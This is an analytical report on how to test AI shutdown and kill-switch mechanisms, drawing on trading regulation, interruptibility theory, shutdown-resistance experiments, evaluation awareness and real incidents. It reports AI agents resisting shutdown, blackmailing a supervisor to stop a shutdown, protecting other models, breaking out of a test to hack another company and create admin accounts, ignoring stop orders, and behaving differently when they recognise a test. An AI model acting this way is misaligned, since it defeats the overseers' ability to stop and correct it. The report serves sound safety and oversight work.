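Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" for emergencies. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

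Cancelling a malfunctioning program's orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and the program may send new orders a moment later. At Knight, someone would also have had to stop the order system itself. The regulation partly covers this. Before firms deploy an algorithm, they must make sure they can switch it off if stressed markets make that necessary.

Firms must test this ability in an environment separate from their live systems. Every year they must also assess and validate their trading systems, controls and plans for keeping the business running. The assessment includes testing whether their systems and emergency controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

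None of these provisions requires a firm to activate its kill function in live trading, and the annual stress tests must not affect the live systems. A firm can therefore meet these requirements without finding out whether its kill function would cancel real orders.

In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing for national supervisors that covers the testing of trading algorithms and touches on AI (ESMA 2026). The briefing is not binding, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

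The caution about live systems is understandable, since a mistaken cancellation could leave a firm with large positions that it had meant to balance with other trades. But a firm can test when that risk is small, for example by using the kill function to cancel whatever orders remain at the end of a trading day and then checking with each market that none are left.

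## Experiments on AI models and the limits of simulated shutdowns

Unlike a trip breaker, many current AI models can recognise a test. Some AI agents also keep learning from what happens to them, whereas Knight's order system did not learn from its trades.

### Why a learning agent may avoid interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

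An agent can also learn to rely on interruptions. Suppose that whenever the retailer stops its refund agent, staff take over the hardest open cases, and only the rest count towards the agent's score. Behaviour that triggers a stop would then raise the score.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after many interruptions, it still ends up acting as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in the world, so another rule chooses the agent's actions for a while. Their method also needs a way of learning that keeps these forced actions from distorting the agent's estimates of the value of its own choices.

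Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the old estimate towards a target, which combines the reward r with the value of the next situation s′. A factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

- Q-learning's target is r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the best available action a′.
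- Sarsa's target is r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the best action in the next situation is worth 1, the forced action is worth 0, and the operator interrupts half the time. Q-learning always uses the value 1. Sarsa uses 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so on average it values the situation at 0.5 and begins to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change. It draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own way of choosing actions, as if nobody had interrupted.

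The proofs hold only under strict conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop can't work every time. Under one schedule the proof allows, the agent would ignore about one press of the stop button in seven after 1,000 steps, and one in 14 after a million. Both rates are too high for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily be given the same property. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models, so the theorems don't cover the agents that companies now want to stop.

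### What drills could teach an agent

Suppose the supplier of the retailer's model trains it on customers' logs, where every stop drill leaves some half-finished refunds. If the scoring counts these refunds as failures, training discourages whatever tends to precede a stop. Even Q-learning would have this problem, because the logs would record the stop as a bad outcome in the world rather than as a forced action.

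The supplier could delete the interrupted cases, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. A refund that takes ten minutes is ten times as likely to be open when a drill begins as one that takes a minute, so deletion would remove more of the long, difficult cases. The effect is probably small for routine drills. If the agent handles 1,000 cases a day and each drill interrupts 20 of them, 46 drills in a year would affect about 0.25% of that year's cases.

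It matters more if the supplier gives those records extra weight, perhaps to teach the model to stop. The agent would probably get better at passing drills. It might also get better at stopping in emergencies, but later drills would be a poor test of that because they would resemble the training examples. The retailer would need to keep some kinds of drill out of the training data.

Regular drills raise another difficulty, because Orseau and Armstrong obtained their results for interruptions with an element of chance. They suggest that an agent that is off every night at 2 a.m., or is warned of a stop, may need a completely different solution, because the operator then wants it to prepare. Preparation is useful before maintenance, but it spoils a test because the agent is no longer busy when the stop arrives.

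Some models also reason about training itself. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, that the model GLM-5.3 spontaneously reasoned about how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training. Cam suggests that developers remove information about specific tests and oversight methods from their models' training data. Cam says the argument relies heavily on intuition, but the retailer could follow the suggestion with very little effort by keeping its drill schedule and scripts off the public web.

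### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down mid-task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results. Palisade asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

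The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because Palisade had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When Palisade gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", it resisted 2% of the time.

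Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting. The two accounts may describe different conditions, because Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its placement, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). A retailer can't assume an instruction that works in one place will work in the other.

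### Resistance or conflicting instructions?

The main rival explanation is that the models had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports experiments on this in a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
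|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first or tried to hand in its answers early, so the 7% is not comparable with Palisade's rates. They also tried the third and fourth conditions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and found no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

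A thousand successes put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for that wording in that environment. The researchers expect that resistance could return in a modified version.

They had also changed two things at once. Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently because it treated silence as the way to accept a shutdown, so the new prompt told it to keep requesting tasks. Some of the earlier failures were therefore misunderstandings about how to stop. The retailer should tell the agent in its stop message exactly what it must do, such as issue no more refunds and leave the open cases as they are.

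Palisade's researchers accept that ambiguity may play a part, but Live Science quotes them as saying that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation". Their clearer prompts had not removed all the resistance. Google DeepMind tried those prompts in its set-up and found that they worked less well than the prompt it had written. This suggests that the remaining resistance depended on wording, which fits the ambiguity explanation. But Google DeepMind wrote its prompt after studying how the model had failed, and an operator can't do that for an emergency that nobody has foreseen.

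A critic commenting on the post thought the results were what one should expect from any capable agent with a goal, since an agent can't finish its task once it has been switched off. In the critic's view, explicit instructions currently outweigh that reasoning, but developers can't write instructions for every situation. One of the researchers replied that the experiments showed only a narrow, task-specific form of this behavior and gave no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation.

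I don't think the retailer has to settle this question to plan a test. Its agent nearly always has unfinished work when a stop arrives, so the most reassuring control, in which the models had finished the maths, doesn't apply. The dispute matters more for deciding what to do after a failed test. Clearer instructions may fix the problem permanently if the original ones were ambiguous, but if the agent tends to protect its goals, the problem may come back in a form the new instructions don't cover.

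Thorstad gives further reasons not to generalise from Palisade's results. The results come from one study of one task, in which continuing to work harmed nobody. Once Palisade had told the models to comply, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve models might be evidence that resistance is not widespread. That is a fair argument about catastrophic risk, but a retailer that uses Grok 4 would still have reason to worry.

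### Later models

Experiments in 2026 also tested whether one model would protect another. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes interfered with the shutdown of another model it had cooperated well with in the past. A company that runs several agents together would therefore have reason to test shutdown on the whole group as well as on each agent alone.

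In separate work, a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses hardly ever use language that does. Song, who led the work at Berkeley, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language. If so, emphasis on the goal doesn't explain her team's results, although other features of the scenarios might.

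Developers have since replaced all the models in Palisade's experiment, some of them several times. The 2025 rates show that non-compliance is possible and that wording matters a great deal, but they can't be used to predict how often a model released in November 2026 would ignore a stop.

### Models that recognise tests

In many of these experiments, the models may have known that the shutdown wasn't real. Google DeepMind had a second copy of Gemini read the model's written reasoning from the runs where it failed to comply. The reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failures without an advance instruction to comply and in 89% of the failures with one.

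Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it. Nolan's source was the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) gave rates of evaluation awareness of 1% to 2% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

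The rates for 2026 are higher. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length, according to the trade news site Forkast. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic measures something narrower. Its investigators look at a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored high for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures can be compared with one another but not with Apollo's. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates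 how much evaluation awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

Counting how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning may miss cases where it is aware of the test but doesn't mention it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight outside a test's scenario, and warn that this reasoning may not stay visible. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

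### How awareness changes test results

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But those features may do more than signal a test, so weakening them could have affected the model's behaviour in other ways.

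peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. With one extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work of a couple of days very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task.

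OpenAI's researchers found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), where all six models tested did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real service. In these long tasks, an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond, which is fairly close to facing a stop request. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

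A model that mistakes a stop message for part of a puzzle may try to solve the puzzle instead of stopping, and Gemini's reasoning in the shutdown experiment seems to fit this pattern. A simulated stop test can therefore make an agent look either more or less obedient than it would be in service, and the operator can't correct for the bias without knowing its direction.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated stops and the model complies every time. If the model recognised 43% of them as tests, discarding those leaves 570 successes, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises only modestly, from about 0.3% to 0.5%. But the developer can't be sure which stops the model recognised, or whether it recognised all of them. If it did, the developer may have learned nothing about how the model would respond to a stop it believes is real.

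A perfect score on a test can be weak evidence that a model is reliable. OpenAI planted an easy way to cheat in a set of hacking problems, and GPT-6 Astra never used it, while another OpenAI model, Sol, used it most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Transformer reports that Apollo ran its own tests of Astra and said that the low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

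### Do live tests avoid the problem?

A live stop test removes many of the clues that a scenario is invented, because the customers, orders and payment system are real and the agent really stops. Simulations can come closer to live conditions than they used to. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, proposes making tests of a new model more realistic by starting from real conversations with identifying details removed. The retailer could replay last month's refund cases and insert a stop message halfway through. That would cost little and put no customer's money at risk, but the agent still couldn't send a real refund, and it might notice.

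Live tests also provide data that simulations can't. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that even methods for measuring evaluation awareness must be checked against data from real service. If the retailer's agent complied in 99% of simulated stops but only 90% of live ones, the retailer would know not to rely on the simulation.

But an agent can recognise a live drill too. If the stop always comes at ten on a Tuesday morning, in the same words, an agent with any record of earlier stops can easily identify it as a drill. Models are known to recognise particular tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which published test of web searching it was taking and decrypted the answers.

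Frequent drills might turn this to the operator's advantage. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose making real use resemble a safety test, so that a model that behaves well only when observed can never be confident that it is unobserved. If the retailer runs 46 drills a year and has a real emergency every two years, about 99% of its stop messages are drills. An agent that complies with drills would then also comply in an emergency if it couldn't tell the two apart, so the drills have to come at irregular times and use the same wording and channel as a real stop.

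I find this argument attractive but incomplete. It assumes that an agent that suspects a drill will behave well, which Hsu and Arnesen's results give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that emergencies look like drills to the agent. After a drill, the retailer restarts the agent within the hour and the open refunds go through. In a real emergency, the agent may already have made 100 bad payments, or a fraudster may have sent it a message telling it to ignore any request to stop. The agent would then have evidence in its own records that the situation is not routine.

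Raising the stakes inside a test helps only a little. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs where the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced, but they don't claim that it believed them. When an agent might cause serious harm, the operator can't create the real stakes just for a test. A successful live drill is therefore good evidence that the agent stops on request during ordinary work, but much weaker evidence that it would stop when something has gone badly wrong with the agent itself.

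### What this means for enforced stops

Most of these doubts concern the cooperative stop. Evaluation awareness doesn't weaken a test of revoking the agent's credentials, as long as the tester blocks the cooperative route and the agent can't reach the systems that enforce the stop.

Palisade's set-up failed that second condition because the models could access the shutdown script. The retailer can check its own set-up for the same problem without stopping anything, by listing what the agent's account has permission to read and change. If the list includes the stop command, the monitor's settings or stored credentials, the retailer should remove those permissions before it tests anything else.

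The agent can still affect the human parts of the shutdown path. In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Such a threat interferes with the decision to stop, before any enforcement begins. A model can also mislead whoever confirms the stop. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The retailer should therefore confirm the stop from the payment system's records, not from the agent's own report.

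## AI systems stopped in practice and what the law requires

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report on the break-in gives times for many of the alerts and for the staff's responses, so outsiders can see where the shutdown process was slow.

The agents were easier to stop than a public service usually would be. They were taking an internal test of hacking skill, so no customer lost a service when they stopped, and OpenAI needed no fallback. OpenAI also ran the models, the test and most of the systems it had to shut down.

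### From the first alert to the last running copy

| Date (2026) | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the agents' activity was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
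| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Hacking evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work using this family of models had shut down | OpenAI locked down the models' files |
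| 29 July | Staff found another version from the same family | They shut it down |

Detection worked on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised against stopping it. An alert about network activity may not look alarming when it comes from a test of hacking skill. If OpenAI had tested its stop command that week, the command might well have worked without revealing this problem. A useful drill would have sent the on-call staff a realistic, ambiguous alert and recorded whether they stopped the run.

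Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in either. On 5 July, responders interrupted the agents by taking the service offline and revoking their credentials. OpenAI then blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the evaluations, and about a day later agents reached the internet again by another route. After the Salem failures, the NRC required reactor operators to establish the cause of an unplanned shutdown before restarting. OpenAI's responders had worked out how the service was compromised, but not that agents in separate tests were working together.

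On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time the agents gained control of more research systems and created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the delay was spent on each of investigating, deciding and carrying out the order. An operator needs those separate times to shorten such a delay, and a drill is an easy way to collect them.

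The report that everything had shut down was also wrong. Six days later, on 29 July, staff found a version still running and handling little traffic. The AWS customer had a similar problem with the runaway agent. OpenAI doesn't report that the overlooked version did any harm. A version that is hardly used is easy to leave off a list of known jobs, so staff should also check what each machine is running.

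OpenAI's responders stopped the runs from outside, whereas Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, first told her own AI agent to stop. According to Fortune (2026), the agent had begun deleting her emails in bulk, although she had told it not to act without her approval. It ignored her repeated instructions to stop, and she had to cut it off. In this single real case, the cooperative stop failed and the enforced stop worked. Yue's agent was also easier to stop than OpenAI's agents, which had created 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI had to remove.

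### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's plan covers most of the shutdown path, but much of the plan was unfinished in August. The technical report lists several tools under "Changes made" but then describes them as still in development.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning and page staff at any hour | In use, with wider coverage under way |
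| Staff pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In place for the most severe alerts |
| Automatic termination of an evaluation when paged staff don't answer | In development |
| Tools that halt every evaluation of one type, or every one using a given agent or task | In development |
| Automated probes that regularly check whether controls work | Being added |
| A protocol on who may pause, end or restart work | In preparation |
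| Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases | Eventual aim |

Under the 30-minute rule, staff need evidence that an alert is false to let a run continue. On 27 June, they could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule will cause more spurious trips, but these do little harm in research because staff can rerun an interrupted evaluation later.

If the rule had applied on 19 July, the pause would have been due by 12:33, before the agents created the administrator account. But the alert that day came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of the system that monitors the models' reasoning. An operator with several monitors would need the same rule for all of them. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so if a notification took that long and staff then used their full half hour, the activity could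 continue for an hour.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI explains that its investigators used hindsight to make the monitoring better at recognising the behaviour in this incident, so it might do less well on a new kind of incident. Staff would also have to respond to the page by stopping the agents. More than a day would be plenty of time for that under the new rule, but the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

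The planned tools for halting whole classes of work address a different delay. On 19 July, responders began by stopping active runs and disabling the evaluation across the research environment, but they didn't fully block new launches until the next day. A single command could be much faster, but it could have hidden faults. For example, it might miss a run with the wrong label. The automated probes are the part of the plan closest to a nuclear test schedule, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they will operate the halt command. Its report describes no live shutdown test on a public service.

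In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some of its model training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety. OpenAI had concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. The company said the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Because OpenAI had set the threshold in advance, staff only had to decide whether the model had reached it, not whether the risk justified a pause. But nobody had to act within minutes, so the pause is little evidence of how well OpenAI can stop a system in an emergency.

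### Two public models withdrawn in one evening

Public models have also been withdrawn suddenly, though not as tests. These withdrawals exercised parts of the shutdown path that a developer would hesitate to exercise on purpose.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the example it had seen was serious.

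The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could cut off all users, but not only those the order covered. A test of the full shutdown a week earlier would have succeeded without revealing this gap. A developer can look for such gaps on paper by listing the groups it might have to cut off, such as one country or one industry, and checking that its systems can identify them.

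Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after the order arrived. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the status notice on an outage-tracking site, gives a time equivalent to 8:50 p.m. Eastern. Anthropic may have cut access somewhat earlier. The delay also includes the time it took to read the order and decide what it meant, so the technical step could have been much shorter.

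Anthropic couldn't complete the withdrawal alone, because customers also reach its models through other companies. It asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, had built Fable 5 into its product. Almost six hours after the government's order, Notion announced that it had disabled the model, according to *Notion incident* (2026), a page from another outage tracker, Pingoru. A test that covered only Anthropic's website would have missed both routes.

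Notion told customers that their custom agents would use an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in place of Fable 5, so the agents could presumably keep working, perhaps less well. This was possible because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. A fallback from the same supplier does not protect a customer from a stop that covers all of that supplier's models, which is another case of common-cause failure.

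A fallback can also fail under the extra load. About an hour and a quarter after the suspension notice, Anthropic's status log recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8. The log does not list a cause, so it is unclear whether customers moving over from Fable 5 caused them. According to IsDown (2026), Anthropic had also recorded errors on at least one model on each of the previous five days. In a planned test, engineers could compare the fallback's traffic and errors with those of an ordinary evening to see whether the extra load was causing errors.

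The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce. Anthropic could stop its own drill after ten minutes if it was harming customers, but it couldn't end this suspension. A business that relies on a model therefore needs a fallback that can last for weeks.

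The withdrawal is good evidence that a leading developer can remove public models within hours, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an emergency caused by a model. The order concerned who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so cutting off access was enough, and neither model tried to prevent it. If a model were already sending payments or changing files, the developer and its customers would also have to end the tasks in progress and check what the agents had left running.

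### GPT-4o: a rollback and a retirement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI said the full rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

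ChatGPT kept running throughout, so this was more a replacement than a stop. It took far longer than the withdrawal of Fable 5, perhaps because OpenAI had to move its users onto another version without an outage. A developer could prepare two procedures, a quick stop that causes an outage and a slower replacement that avoids one. It should practise and time both, because staff who have practised only the replacement may choose it even when a day is too long to wait.

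User objections can also make a model hard to retire. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 worked as a technical fallback, but many users objected, some because they had become attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

A test that measures only whether the fallback answers requests wouldn't reveal this kind of resistance. The operator also needs to decide beforehand who can approve a restart and on what grounds. Bringing back an old model because customers miss it may be reasonable after an ordinary retirement, but it would be much more dangerous after a safety shutdown, when customers might complain just as loudly.

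### Why cutting the power may not stop a data centre

So far, developers have carried out every stop themselves or asked business partners to do it. If a developer can't or won't act, a government might consider cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that US authorities could not do this quickly within the law, and that cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop".

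Colgan and colleagues treat it as the last of six steps. The first five are monitoring, voluntary disconnection or revoking of credentials, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre's operator, and forced disconnection from the network. They imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines. The firm's agent breaks into several hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer can't stop the agent because it has no control over the adapted agent or the machines running it. The firm can't revoke all the agent's credentials because the agent has created some that nobody has listed.

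The scenario is invented, but OpenAI's agents had already created accounts for themselves in July. Colgan and colleagues point out that the earlier steps may not fail independently. A capable agent might cause a common-cause failure by deceiving the people who would order a stop and compromising the systems that would carry it out.

Backup power is the main technical obstacle. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running when the grid fails, and this equipment works just as well when someone cuts the grid supply deliberately. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

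Data centres in Virginia have shown the same behaviour on a large scale. On 10 July 2024, a series of faults disturbed the voltage on the grid there, and dozens of data centres switched to backup power at about the same time. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, puts the number at 60, while *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts it at about 70. In February 2025, about 40 data centres did the same after a fault on a high-voltage line. Blunt and Hiller report that those 40 had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes.

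The *Incident Review* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that the data centres had switched to backup power to protect their equipment from the voltage disturbance. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies describe a common arrangement in which a data centre switches to backup if the voltage falls below roughly 70% to 80% of normal three times within a minute, and stays there until someone resets it by hand. In the 2024 event, the data centres' demand didn't return to the grid for hours.

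A utility that cut off a data centre couldn't confirm from its own meter that the computers had stopped, because consumption would fall to zero even if they were running on generators. Someone would have to check inside the building or observe the agent's activity, and probably shut off the batteries and generators as well. An operator willing to let that person in could have turned off the machines itself.

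Suddenly removing so much demand can also harm other people. When demand falls, the voltage can rise, and grid operators had to act in both Virginia events. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports a later case in which a data centre's disconnection made the power flicker in homes from Washington to Chicago. To test this kind of stop on a working data centre, a government would need the grid operator's cooperation and should probably reduce the load in stages, although a gradual test wouldn't show what happens in a sudden emergency cut.

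The legal obstacles may take longer to overcome than the technical ones. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere first. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller sites could host a copy.

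Colgan and colleagues consider only agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and only US domestic authority. They also set aside civilisational emergencies, in which officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Within those limits, their argument about backup power is strong because the equipment has already worked as they describe. Their argument about the speed of the courts is more of a prediction, since a judge could act faster than usual in an emergency. Officials could test that part cheaply with a rehearsal in which lawyers draft the order and find out who would have to sign it, without shutting anything down.

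### Does the law require anyone to test the switch?

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how the stop would work. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives, goes some way towards the practical side. As introduced, it would order the Department of Homeland Security to make large AI companies maintain the technical ability to do four things:

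- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill would initially cover companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. The retailer with the refund agent would almost certainly not be covered, but the company that supplies its model might be.

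After a serious incident, the department could order a company to stop a system. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order.

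This verification is a sensible way to deal with false confirmations, such as the one at OpenAI on 23 July. But it comes only after an order, when the switch has already worked or failed, and the bill requires no regular test before then. If hidden faults appear once every two years on average, the illustrative rate in the earlier calculations, a switch that nobody had used or tested for three years would have a 78% chance of being faulty.

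The true figure would vary among the four abilities. AI companies routinely suspend individual accounts, so they would soon notice if that stopped working. They seldom shut down an entire model, so that ability is the most likely to have hidden faults.

The department might be able to add a test requirement when writing the detailed rules, because a company can hardly show that it maintains an ability it never checks. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, and these could recommend test intervals. The bill guarantees neither the requirement nor the recommended intervals. It requires the department to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider moving work to a backup or an earlier version. Both would matter for a live test as well as for a real shutdown.

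Two other provisions could affect how much companies test. Under the first, a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that tests its switch and finds a defect. But a company can avoid starting the 30 days by not testing, and the wording appears to excuse even a defect discovered during a real order if the company repairs it in time. Limiting this protection to defects found before an order would give companies a stronger reason to look for them.

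Under the second, a company doesn't have to report incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". So if its model interfered with a shutdown drill, the company wouldn't have to report it. That removes one reason to avoid drills, but the department might never learn of the interference. The bill defines only red-teaming, which has to take place in a controlled environment, so it is unclear whether a drill on a live service would count as structured testing.

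The exclusion might have covered at least part of the Hugging Face incident, because it began during an internal evaluation. The main model involved was for internal research only, whereas the bill is aimed at companies that make the technology available to others. A regulator could argue that breaking into another company's systems is plainly outside any structured test. I think that is the better reading, but the bill would be clearer if it said so.

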